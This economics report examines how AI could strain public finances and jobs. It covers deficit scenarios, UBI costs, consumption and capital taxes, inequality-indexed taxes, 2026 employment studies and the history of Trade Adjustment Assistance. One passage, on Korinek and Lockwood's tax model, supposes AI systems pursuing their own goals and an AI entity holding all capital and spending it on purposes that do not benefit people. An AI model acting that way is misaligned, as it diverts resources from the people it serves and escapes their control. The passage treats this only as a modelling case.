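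*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) describes a disruptive scenario in which there would be 3 million more people of retirement age by 2036 and about 6 million fewer at work. Better medicine would let people draw pensions for longer, and income would move from wages to more lightly taxed capital. Interest on the debt would cost about $60 billion more, and an AI arms race could add over $350 billion to defence spending across the decade. These interest and defence costs are small compared with the $2.2 trillion that would otherwise be saved each year, so most of the loss must come from longer retirements, fewer workers and the shift towards capital.

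The Budget Lab at Yale University's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) finds that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, in 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their present shares of income. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the extra revenue, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) points out. An earlier Yale model produced more favourable long-run results. Axios reports that debt levelled off relative to the economy in its best case, which combined strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment. In a scenario where many people lost their jobs and received government support, AI still improved the budget, but by less.

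The technology-policy think tank ITIF argues that fears for the tax base are exaggerated. It calculates that the labour share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year before revenue dropped, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, it falls by just under four points a year, so even then revenue might not fall. But revenue would hardly grow either, while unemployment was rising quickly. Checking only whether revenue falls is too easy a test, because a government can run short of money even when its revenue is stable.

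### What a universal basic income would cost

Yale's $216 billion comes to about $630 per American. A UBI of $15,000 a year would cost $5 trillion or more, roughly 16 percent of GDP, so the revenue that growth brings in under current law would cover only a small fraction of it.

The gross figure overstates the burden, since many people would pay for their own UBI through taxes. Suppose the government funded it with a flat 20 percent tax on all personal income, which would raise about enough if nobody changed their behaviour. A single person on $75,000 would receive $15,000 and pay $15,000. A couple with two children would receive $60,000 and come out ahead if they earned less than $300,000. The net transfer would go from people above these break-even points to people below them. But everyone would pay the extra 20 percent on every dollar of income, on top of existing taxes.

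Some supporters of a universal basic income (UBI) would abolish other benefits to save money. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, found that replacing existing programmes with a UBI would direct much more of the money to people who are neither old nor disabled and have no children, and more of it to middle-income households. A disabled person who now receives $20,000 in cash and services would lose $5,000. To avoid such losses, a government would have to keep much of the present system and pay for the UBI as well.

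AI growth would make a UBI easier to fund. In the fourth scenario, the additional income after thirty years is about 26 percent of GDP, and all of it goes to owners of capital. A UBI that still cost 16 percent of GDP would take about three-fifths of that income, or less if the payment rose only with prices. A much richer economy could therefore fund a UBI, but the tax rate would be several times the 15 percent that Dynan and colleagues assume for capital today.

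Other measures for the 10 million people without work in that scenario would cost far less. Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for children and old people, because this work needs little equipment and many families can't afford to buy care. In the 1930s, two public employment programmes each provided about 3 million jobs in a labour force of 50 million. The government could also repair the gaps that long unemployment would open in existing programmes. Americans who spend years without work earn smaller pensions, and many would lose their job-based health insurance.

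### If wages could no longer fund the state

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax if machines could do practically all valuable work. They conclude that the best tax base would move from wages to consumption, and later perhaps to the capital that AI systems control.

Wages are the first base to fail. If *s* is the labour share and *e* measures how strongly hours of work respond to pay, the most that a flat tax on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

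*s* / (1 + *e* × *s*)

With *e* at 0.5, the limit on labour tax revenue is 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30, and less than 10 percent when it is 10. American governments at all levels now collect about 25 percent of GDP. In theory, labour taxes alone could raise that much until the labour share fell to about 29 percent, but by then the required tax rate would be close to 90 percent.

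A tax on consumption would still work because it falls on everyone who buys something, wherever their money came from. If the tax adds 25 percent to every price, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80, the same as if the government had first taken 20 percent of their wages and savings. If the rate never changes, people gain nothing by spending early, so the tax does not discourage saving the way a tax on ordinary investment returns does. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all present American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

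In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, raising a consumption tax ever higher and sharing the revenue equally brings everyone's consumption closer together without reducing growth. This result depends the most on the model's assumptions, because real people evade taxes, trade on black markets and do more for themselves at home when goods become expensive. Korinek and Lockwood accept that the tax rate has a limit, and they find that at that limit, taxing ordinary returns to capital becomes worthwhile despite the harm to investment. They would also tax the rents on things that nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum and perhaps unique datasets.

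The model also leaves out the power that comes with unspent wealth. Someone who owns $50 billion of AI shares and lives on $5 million a year pays very little consumption tax. That makes sense if the only purpose of wealth is future consumption, but the owner could meanwhile use the shares to control companies or finance election campaigns.

Consumption taxes are not enough if resources never reach human consumers, which could happen if AI systems pursued their own goals or if their owners were so rich that they reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all capital and spends part of its output on purposes that the government cannot tax and that do not benefit people. The government then has to take some of the capital each year while leaving enough to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future,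 about 4 percent a year. If capital worth 1,000 grows to 1,200, the government takes 48 and leaves 1,152. With the same 20 percent productivity but people who care more about spreading consumption evenly over time, the best rate is about 11 percent.

Some of these taxes already exist. Value-added taxes are common outside the United States, and corporation tax already applies to non-human legal entities. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think existing systems may be fairly well placed, a point for which they thank the economist Matthew Weinzierl. But Weinzierl's *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) also compares the coming changes in public finance with the creation of the welfare state in the late nineteenth century. The two views are compatible, because replacing most of the American income tax with a value-added tax would be a major change but would use an instrument other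 countries already have. Only the annual tax on capital controlled by AI would be specific to AI, and it is meant for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

### What high taxes on capital would do

In the earlier example, restoring workers' share required a tax on capital income of 28 percent if wages held and 57 percent if they collapsed. To see how such rates affect investment, suppose investors want a return of at least 5 percent a year after tax. At a tax rate of 28 percent, a project has to earn 6.9 percent before tax. At 57 percent, it has to earn 11.6 percent. A data centre that would earn 9 percent before tax gets built under the lower rate, but under the higher rate it doesn't, and the economy loses its output.

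The design of the tax can prevent much of this damage. Economists have long discussed a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately. Suppose the rate is 57 percent and a company invests 100 and receives 105 a year later. The deduction saves it 57, so it puts in only 43 of its own money. The government later takes 57 percent of the 105, which leaves 45.15. The company has earned 5 percent on its 43, the same return as without the tax. A company that turns 100 into 200 still pays a large amount. Korinek and Lockwood warn that such a tax has to treat gains and losses alike, which is difficult because a company with no profits needs a cheque from the government instead of a deduction.

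A cash-flow tax doesn't stop companies from moving their profits abroad. An AI model can serve American customers from Ireland as easily as from the United States, and a subsidiary in any country can own the patents behind it. Dynan and colleagues therefore expect a country that raises capital taxes on its own to collect less revenue and lose more growth than it would if governments acted together.

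Past experience is more encouraging. Kenworthy finds in *The Good Society* that revenue from income taxes in rich democracies grew at about the same pace as revenue from consumption and payroll taxes, even though competition between countries should have held income taxes back more, because companies and rich people can move. However, few of those countries tried to tax profits at close to 57 percent while most of their national income came from software.

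Governments can also tax the owners, who can't relocate as easily as companies can shift profits. Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, estimates that American taxes already apply to about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent, counting gains on unsold shares as income. Liscow would raise existing rates and end the rule that wipes out the tax on a capital gain when the asset's owner dies. Both changes would be expansions in the sense used earlier, and neither requires defining AI or valuing private companies.

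### Taxes and benefits that change automatically

Congress could pass higher tax rates now that take effect only if inequality rises. In *The Rising Tide Tax System*, Burman, Shiller and colleagues (2006) proposed adjusting taxes each year to keep the distribution of after-tax income near a target. Taxes would become more progressive if the rich pulled further ahead and less progressive if they fell back. The economists described this as insurance, and it would serve much the same purpose as the missing contract between future winners and losers discussed earlier.

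In *The AI Age Requires Inequality Insurance* (Project Syndicate, December 2023), Ian Ayres, Aaron Edlin and Robert Shiller consider a country where the top 1 percent receives 20 percent of pre-tax income, and imagine that AI raises that share to 100 percent. The government would have to tax the top 1 percent at 80 percent and give the money to everyone else just to restore the original pre-tax distribution. Funding public services would require a higher rate.

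If the top group's share is *p* and the target is *q*, the required rate is 1 − *q*/*p*. With a target of 20 percent, the required rate is 20 percent if the group's share rises to 25 percent, and 50 percent if it rises to 40 percent. Milder cases are therefore much easier to insure than the extreme one. Ayres and colleagues accept that very high rates could discourage work, so they would settle for partial insurance, like a policy with a deductible. In the extreme case, a rule that offset half of the increase would require a rate of only 40 percent and let the top 1 percent keep 60 percent of income.

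Burman and colleagues also prefer partial indexing, partly because a complete freeze would stop poor people from ever gaining a larger share. They think voters would accept the rule more readily before the change arrives, and cite an experiment in which students were more willing to give up working time to help a friend a year later than the following week. Burman later offered the Tax Policy Center a gentler version that left top rates alone and raised tax credits and deductions for low- and middle-income families when their incomes lagged. It would raise as much revenue as the usual inflation adjustment, so it could not fund a large new benefit.

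Any rule based on taxable income can miss the growth of AI fortunes. If a founder's shares gain $10 billion in value and the founder sells none, tax returns show no increase in inequality. A tax rate tied to inequality in those returns would stay the same in the years when the fortune was growing fastest.

Benefits can have triggers too. Dynan and colleagues suggest that help for displaced workers could begin when unemployment stays above a set level, and that the government could start buying stock when capital's share of national income passes a threshold. They point out that much of the policy debate about Chinese imports came only after the damage was entrenched. With AI, the owners of capital might also have gained enough influence by then to block a response. A false alarm would probably do little harm, since workers also lose jobs to trade and other technologies.

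The unemployment rate can fail to reflect job losses as well as a shift of income towards capital. In the fourth scenario, it rises by only 2 percentage points, while labour force participation falls by 4 because many people stop looking for work. Starting from 4.5 percent, unemployment would reach 6.5 percent, so a trigger at 10 percent would never operate. The share of adults with a job would reflect the whole decline, but it also falls as a population ages, so a threshold based on it would have to allow for ageing.

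### Countries that buy AI from abroad

These estimates all concern a country where many leading AI companies are based. In a country that imports AI, the government can lose revenue when AI replaces workers, even if local firms profit.

Suppose a bank in the Philippines employs clerks for $10 million a year and replaces them with American software that costs $4 million. The bank's profit rises by $6 million, which the Philippines can tax. But tax treaties generally allow a country to tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, so the Philippines can't tax most of the developer's profit. If the tax rates were 20 percent on wages and 25 percent on profits, revenue would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million, and the country would also have to support the former clerks.

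The loss would be greater if the clerks worked in a call centre for an American bank. The bank would buy the software, and the whole $6 million saving would arise in the United States. The Philippines would lose the $10 million in wages and the $2 million in tax, with no local profit to offset either.

A country in this position could withhold tax on payments for foreign software. At 10 percent, the tax on the first bank's purchase would bring in $400,000, though a supplier without close competitors might raise its price. A value-added tax can cover residents' purchases from abroad, but people who have lost their wages buy less. A government with savings could buy shares in foreign AI companies and receive part of their profits as dividends. However, countries that depend on exporting cheap labour are unlikely to have large savings.

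Many countries also lack the benefit programs through which they would pay the money out. The International Labour Organization estimates that nearly half of the world's people, and about nine in ten in low-income countries, don't have even one social protection cash benefit, such as a pension or child allowance. The United States can extend its unemployment insurance, and it can copy Norway's child benefit because it has the tax offices, payment systems and revenue to run one. A poor country could adopt the same law much more easily than it could raise the revenue to fund the benefit. The instruments therefore already exist somewhere in the world, but people without social protection have no benefit to apply for if they lose their work.

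Unemployment insurance would be especially hard to introduce there. Many people work without a contract or a payroll record, so an office could not easily confirm that a freelance translator had lost clients, let alone why. A flat payment to everyone needs fewer records but a lot of money. One dollar a day for each of the nearly 4 billion people without social protection would cost about $1.4 trillion a year. That is more than six times the additional revenue that Iselin and Nunn expect rapid AI growth to bring the US government in 2030.

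## Data so far on jobs, pay and AI company profits

In the budget scenarios, AI puts between 3 and 10 million Americans out of work. Nothing close to that had happened by autumn 2026. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the government raised its job figures for August and September by a combined 84,000.

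National totals can hide a lot of harm, though. Americans move from work into unemployment about 20 million times a year, so another 200,000 moves caused by AI would add only 1 percent. Several more specific signs would help distinguish AI's effects from ordinary job turnover.

| Sign | Ordinary turnover | A larger or more lasting change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment by occupation | Moves together in jobs that AI can and can't do | Rises mainly in jobs that AI can do |
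| Time to find another job | Similar to other layoffs | Much longer |
| Entry-level hiring | Recovers with the economy | Keeps falling where AI can do the work |
| Pay in the next job | Close to the old wage | Lower for many years |
| Labour share | Drifts slowly | Falls by several points in a few years |
| AI companies' profits | Competition wears down high margins | High margins last |

A large change in jobs, pay or AI company profits would show how much existing welfare-state instruments need to expand, but it would not by itself justify AI-specific policy.

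### Unemployment

Researchers usually rank occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or greatly speed up. Copy editors are highly exposed, while roofers are hardly exposed at all. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in exposed occupations, and more of the unemployed would come from them.

In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release, and that exposure among the unemployed had not increased, as a co-author explained for Brookings. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

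Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic use a stricter measure of exposure. They count a task only if a language model could at least double the speed of the work and people already use Claude, Anthropic's model, for it at work. They give full weight to uses in which Claude does the task alone and half weight to those in which it assists a person. They find that the gap in unemployment rates between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30 percent with no measured exposure has barely changed since late 2022.

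The method can detect a gap that widens by about 1 percentage point, so it would pick up a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the most exposed group from 3 to 6 percent. But that group is a quarter of the American labour force, or more than 40 million people, so AI could have put several hundred thousand of them out of work without the effect showing clearly in these data.

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates an effect within that range. It finds that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the year to April 2026 and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, after allowing for jobs AI helped create. That is about 190,000 fewer jobs over the year, a serious loss for the people affected but well within what unemployment insurance can handle.

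Unemployment insurance claims give a more direct count of layoffs. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) match Californian claims to the claimants' occupations. They found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. But claims rose and remained high among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. AI would probably affect these workers first, but the rise could also reflect technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the measure of exposure.

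### Fewer first jobs

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

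Employers have mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as have young workers elsewhere. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which new graduates have not had time to acquire.

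But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for how many workers in each occupation went to college, the difference shrinks to 9 points and is only weakly significant. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. AI may also be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for college attendance removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

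Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the recent gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Higher borrowing costs also don't explain why the gap is concentrated among young people in jobs that AI can automate.

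Denmark provides a better test of whether AI is the cause, because researchers there know which employers use it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours and compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Average earnings and hours did not change, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

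Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, as it had in the United States. But it fell no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect the firms using it to cut those jobs first.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the AI explanation, but other versions remain possible. Suppose an advertising agency without chatbots loses clients to one that has them, and stops hiring juniors. AI has reduced hiring at the firm that did not adopt it, so a comparison between the two firms would miss this effect or even show the opposite. Firms may also hire fewer people because they expect to need fewer once AI improves. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before the American gap widened by 4 percentage points between July 2025 and June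 2026.

A lack of hiring doesn't necessarily raise unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the rate at which young Americans start jobs in exposed occupations has dropped by 14 percent since 2022, though the result is barely statistically significant. But the unemployment rate of young workers in those occupations is flat. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this wider measure had not risen significantly from earlier summers either. Some graduates who would have become junior programmers have presumably taken other jobs or gone back to college. A graduate who works in a café counts as employed, although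 the job may pay far less than the one they trained for.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a training group that several AI companies support. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

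The fall of 700,000 is more informative than the 1.5 million figure, which assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. More than half of the 1.5 million are jobs that never existed. The report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

The shift from firing to hiring matters for policy because American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so someone who has never been hired cannot claim it. Wage insurance does not help someone with no previous wage either. So far, the main harm that may be due to AI falls on people whom the best-known American instruments do not cover. They could be covered without a benefit specific to AI, either by a jobseeker's allowance like the one in Wyden's draft bills or by Anthropic's proposed payments to people who cannot find a first job. Neither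 requires an official to determine whether a company would have hired the applicant if AI did not exist, which would be even harder than determining why it dismissed someone.

### Finding another job, and what it pays

Too few people have lost jobs to AI for long-term study, so the best available evidence comes from earlier technologies. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used four decades of data on individual American workers. People who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than people displaced from more stable occupations. Their real earnings fell by more than 3 percent in the new job, while the other group's losses were negligible, according to the research note as quoted in Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers*.

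AlgeriaTech's *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses* reports that, over the ten years after a layoff, the earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people displaced for other reasons. If three people each started at $60,000 and the one who kept their job earned 20 percent more after ten years, that person would earn $72,000, the person displaced for another reason about $69,000, and the person displaced by technology about $66,000. Mei and Rindels attribute much of the difference to "occupational downgrading", in which people move to jobs that require less skill because their old skills have lost value.

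These results are slight evidence against the claim that the cause of a job loss doesn't matter. Losing a job to technology has been worse than losing one for other reasons, though similar in kind. The timing is a problem for wage insurance, because the lapsed American scheme stopped paying after two years, while the gap in these data starts small and widens over a decade. A longer scheme would help more, as would progressive taxes and universal benefits, which have no time limit.

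Mei and Rindels also find that recent graduates may be the best equipped to recover from displacement, even though many people expect AI to hurt them most. This is consistent with the findings on hiring, because it concerns young people who already had jobs and lost them.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate how well workers could cope if AI took their jobs. Their index of "adaptive capacity" combines workers' savings and age, the number of jobs nearby and how well their skills transfer to other occupations. For example, a software developer in a big city with savings can get through a few months of job hunting more easily than a small-town clerk without savings. The index covers 356 occupations and almost 96 percent of the workforce. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in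 occupations with above-average capacity to adapt.

That leaves about 10.6 million highly exposed workers who would find it harder to adapt. Better general benefits would matter most to them. The index is more reliable for scattered layoffs than for a shock to many occupations at once. A developer's skills may transfer well to data analysis, but that is little help if AI is replacing data analysts too. A city full of office jobs also becomes a worse place to look for work when all its offices stop hiring.

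### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

Bruenig expects AI to lower the premium on highly paid mental work. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, partly supports this but also predicts a much larger increase in wealth inequality. In the British survey data it uses, about 60 percent of workers near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent near the bottom (the 10th). These high earners also own the most wealth and keep more of it in risky assets with high returns, such as shares.

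In Rockall and colleagues' model, AI lowers the wages of exposed workers by taking over tasks, raises wages generally by making the economy more productive, and raises the returns to owners of capital by increasing demand for it. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything. In the model, AI lowers the coefficient for wages by 1.73 points and raises the one for wealth by 7.18. In the same model, the earlier automation of routine work raises both coefficients, by 2.05 points for wages and 6.89 for wealth.

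A well-paid lawyer may therefore lose some salary to AI but gain more from a share portfolio, while a cleaner gets a small raise and owns no shares. Someone who looked only at wages would conclude that Britain had become more equal. So even if pay gaps narrow, that is not a reason to worry less about distribution. This result does not undermine Bruenig's wider programme, which includes public ownership and taxes on capital.

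The wage compression is uncertain because it depends on AI replacing high earners rather than making them more productive. Rockall and colleagues find that many well-paid jobs are the kind that AI complements. When they allow for this, high earners lose less, low earners gain less or even lose, and wage inequality may not fall. Experiments and theory also support the opposite possibility. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Guillermo Cruces and others, who explain that AI could help less-educated workers most by relaxing mental constraints that hold them back more than they do other workers.

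The evidence on actual pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no adjustment in base pay, though their measure excludes bonuses and company shares, and Humlum and Vestergaard find no change in Danish wages. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth in highly exposed American occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent among service workers, while top earners showed no significant change, which is the reverse of what Bruenig expects.

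The figure for service workers is hard to believe, given that almost nobody else has found any effect on pay. Few service occupations are highly exposed, so a handful of unusual ones could produce it. The overall result deserves more attention, because Azar and colleagues, cited earlier, also found lower wages at firms that can substitute AI for labour. If these studies are right, the first people to lose from AI may be workers who keep their jobs, and neither unemployment insurance nor wage insurance covers them.

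Such losses would also barely show in the labour share. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The total is less than 0.1 percent of American GDP, no more than the labour share usually falls in a year. The share would still be a good indicator of a drastic change like the one in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

In the IMF paper's model, taxing capital reduces inequality but also greatly reduces output. In an extended version, firms choose how much AI to adopt, and they adopt a lot because replacing expensive workers saves so much money. A 15 percent tax on capital lowers the Gini coefficients for wages and wealth by 3.4 and 3.7 points after transfers. But it also discourages AI adoption, which reduces output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent, nearly twice the losses from the same tax under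 earlier automation. These losses are very large for such a modest rate, and they depend on how readily firms in the model give up AI when it becomes more expensive. The cash-flow tax described earlier should do less damage.

### Where the profits go

Bruenig also argues that competition will keep AI companies' profits ordinary. Prices have fallen fast, but profit margins can still rise if costs fall faster. If a company cuts its price from $10 to $1 while its costs fall from $8 to 20 cents, its margin rises from 20 to 80 percent. Bruenig's argument holds only if rivals force prices down towards costs, including the cost of developing the model.

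Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor, o3, by 80 percent. Once a free model can do a task, no company can charge much more than the cost of running it, unless customers will pay for convenience, security or a familiar product.

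A leading company can therefore earn high profits only while it stays ahead. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $200 million a month above its running costs until an open-weight rival catches up. The company breaks even if the rival takes five months and makes a $1.4 billion profit if the rival takes a year. Leads might grow longer if AI systems begin to speed up the development of their own successors.

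Market shares have also shifted quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that OpenAI's share of the business market for language models had dropped from 50 to 25 percent in under two years, while Anthropic had reached 32 percent and Google 20. Three companies with about three-quarters of the market could still keep prices high, but OpenAI's rapid decline shows that its lead was not a secure monopoly. OpenAI was also losing money, reportedly about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. These losses hardly suggest excessive profits now, but they don't rule them out later, since investors fund such losses because they expect large profits to follow.

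The suppliers of AI companies were already making large profits. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, earned $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, a profit margin of about 56 percent. Competition between AI developers doesn't reduce this margin and may increase it, because they all bid for the same scarce chips. Cloud computing is also profitable. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of about 37 percent in 2024, compared with about 5 percent in the rest of the company, although much of the division's business was unrelated to AI.

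Bruenig may therefore be right about the companies that make models but wrong about the industry as a whole. Nvidia's margin of 56 percent looks more like economic rent than an ordinary return, although some of its profit rewards years of risky investment, and rival chips from Google, Amazon and AMD may reduce its margins. A tax on excess profits in any industry would reach this profit and a levy on companies that sell AI models would not, which is a reason to prefer a general instrument to an AI-specific one on this point.

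The distribution of the rent also depends on who owns the companies that earn it. Nvidia and Amazon are publicly traded, so ordinary pension funds hold their shares and a public wealth fund could buy shares now. If profits moved from chip makers to privately held AI developers, they would go to fewer people even if the total stayed the same.

### What more capable systems could change

Most of these data cover chatbots and early AI agents, and employers take time to reorganise work around a new tool. In the Danish survey, about 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for workers who switched occupations after adopting chatbots than for other employed people, but too few switched to affect the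 average. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that work can change substantially before earnings or hours do.

Use also lags far behind what is technically possible. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but in their data people used Claude for only 33 percent. Even the 94 percent is based on ratings of what language models could do in early 2023.

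Past trends are a particularly poor guide if jobs disappear only when AI can do every part of them. A paralegal's work, for example, might consist of ten tasks. When AI takes over nine, the paralegal can concentrate on the tenth and handle many more cases. Their pay may rise, and if cheaper legal help attracts enough clients, the firm may hire more paralegals. When AI can also do the tenth task, the firm no longer needs any paralegals. Until then, employment data would show a healthy occupation. In other jobs, each automated task may slightly reduce the number of workers, so the trend would give some warning.

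Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if employers suddenly laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of occupations, American unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent. That would put about 15 million more people out of work, one and a half times as many as in Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario.

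## Earlier programmes limited to one cause of job loss

In 1962 the US Congress created two programmes for workers who might lose their jobs to economic change. It passed the Manpower Development and Training Act because it feared automation, and set up Trade Adjustment Assistance because it was about to let tariffs fall. Only Trade Adjustment Assistance required workers to prove why their jobs had disappeared.

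### The automation scare of the 1960s

The training act paid for courses and gave trainees a weekly allowance. At first the allowance went mainly to unemployed heads of household with at least three years' work experience, a group that roughly matched the factory workers Congress meant to help. But these workers qualified whether they had lost their jobs to automation, a recession or an employer's bankruptcy. By 1966 unemployment had dropped below 4 percent and most experienced workers could find a job without training, so officials turned to poor and badly educated jobseekers, many of them young. Roughly 2 million people had enrolled by 1973, when Congress replaced the act with a broader training law.

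The act was a general instrument, although fear of machines had prompted it. Because no rule tied it to automation, it could remain useful after that fear had faded, but it also drifted away from the displaced workers it was meant for.

Congress also set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that machines eliminate particular jobs, but that total unemployment depends mainly on whether spending in the economy grows fast enough. That reasoning holds only while employers still need people. The commission recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for people whom private employers would not hire. Neither required that a machine had taken the recipient's job, so the commission's position was close to Bruenig's. Congress never enacted a general income floor.

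Some unions and employers set up "automation funds" in those years. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026) describes one at the meatpacker Armour, where managers learned from early failures how to combine retraining with help to move house. Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, thinks such funds reduced the harm but did not undo it.

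### Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022

Under the original TAA test, workers had to show that trade agreements had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Those who succeeded could receive up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance. For more than six years, officials turned down every application, 26 in all. The first approvals came in November 1969.

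In 1974 Congress loosened the test and gave officials 60 days to decide. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration applied the test more strictly and Congress cut the benefits. Leibenluft puts the approval rate at 81 percent in 1980 and below 15 percent in the next two years. GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Labor Department had already denied about 60 percent of petitions in 1980. The two 1980 figures are consistent if Leibenluft counts workers and GAO counts petitions, since one petition from a car plant could cover thousands of people. Both sources put the failure rate at about 85 percent in 1981. A causal test leaves a lot to judgement, so a government that dislikes a programme can shrink it without repealing it.

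Congress extended Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to some makers of components in 2002 and to service workers in 2009. Officials certified about 280,000 people as eligible in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. TAA was still small compared with the harm it was meant to address. Chinese imports eliminated about 2 million jobs, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

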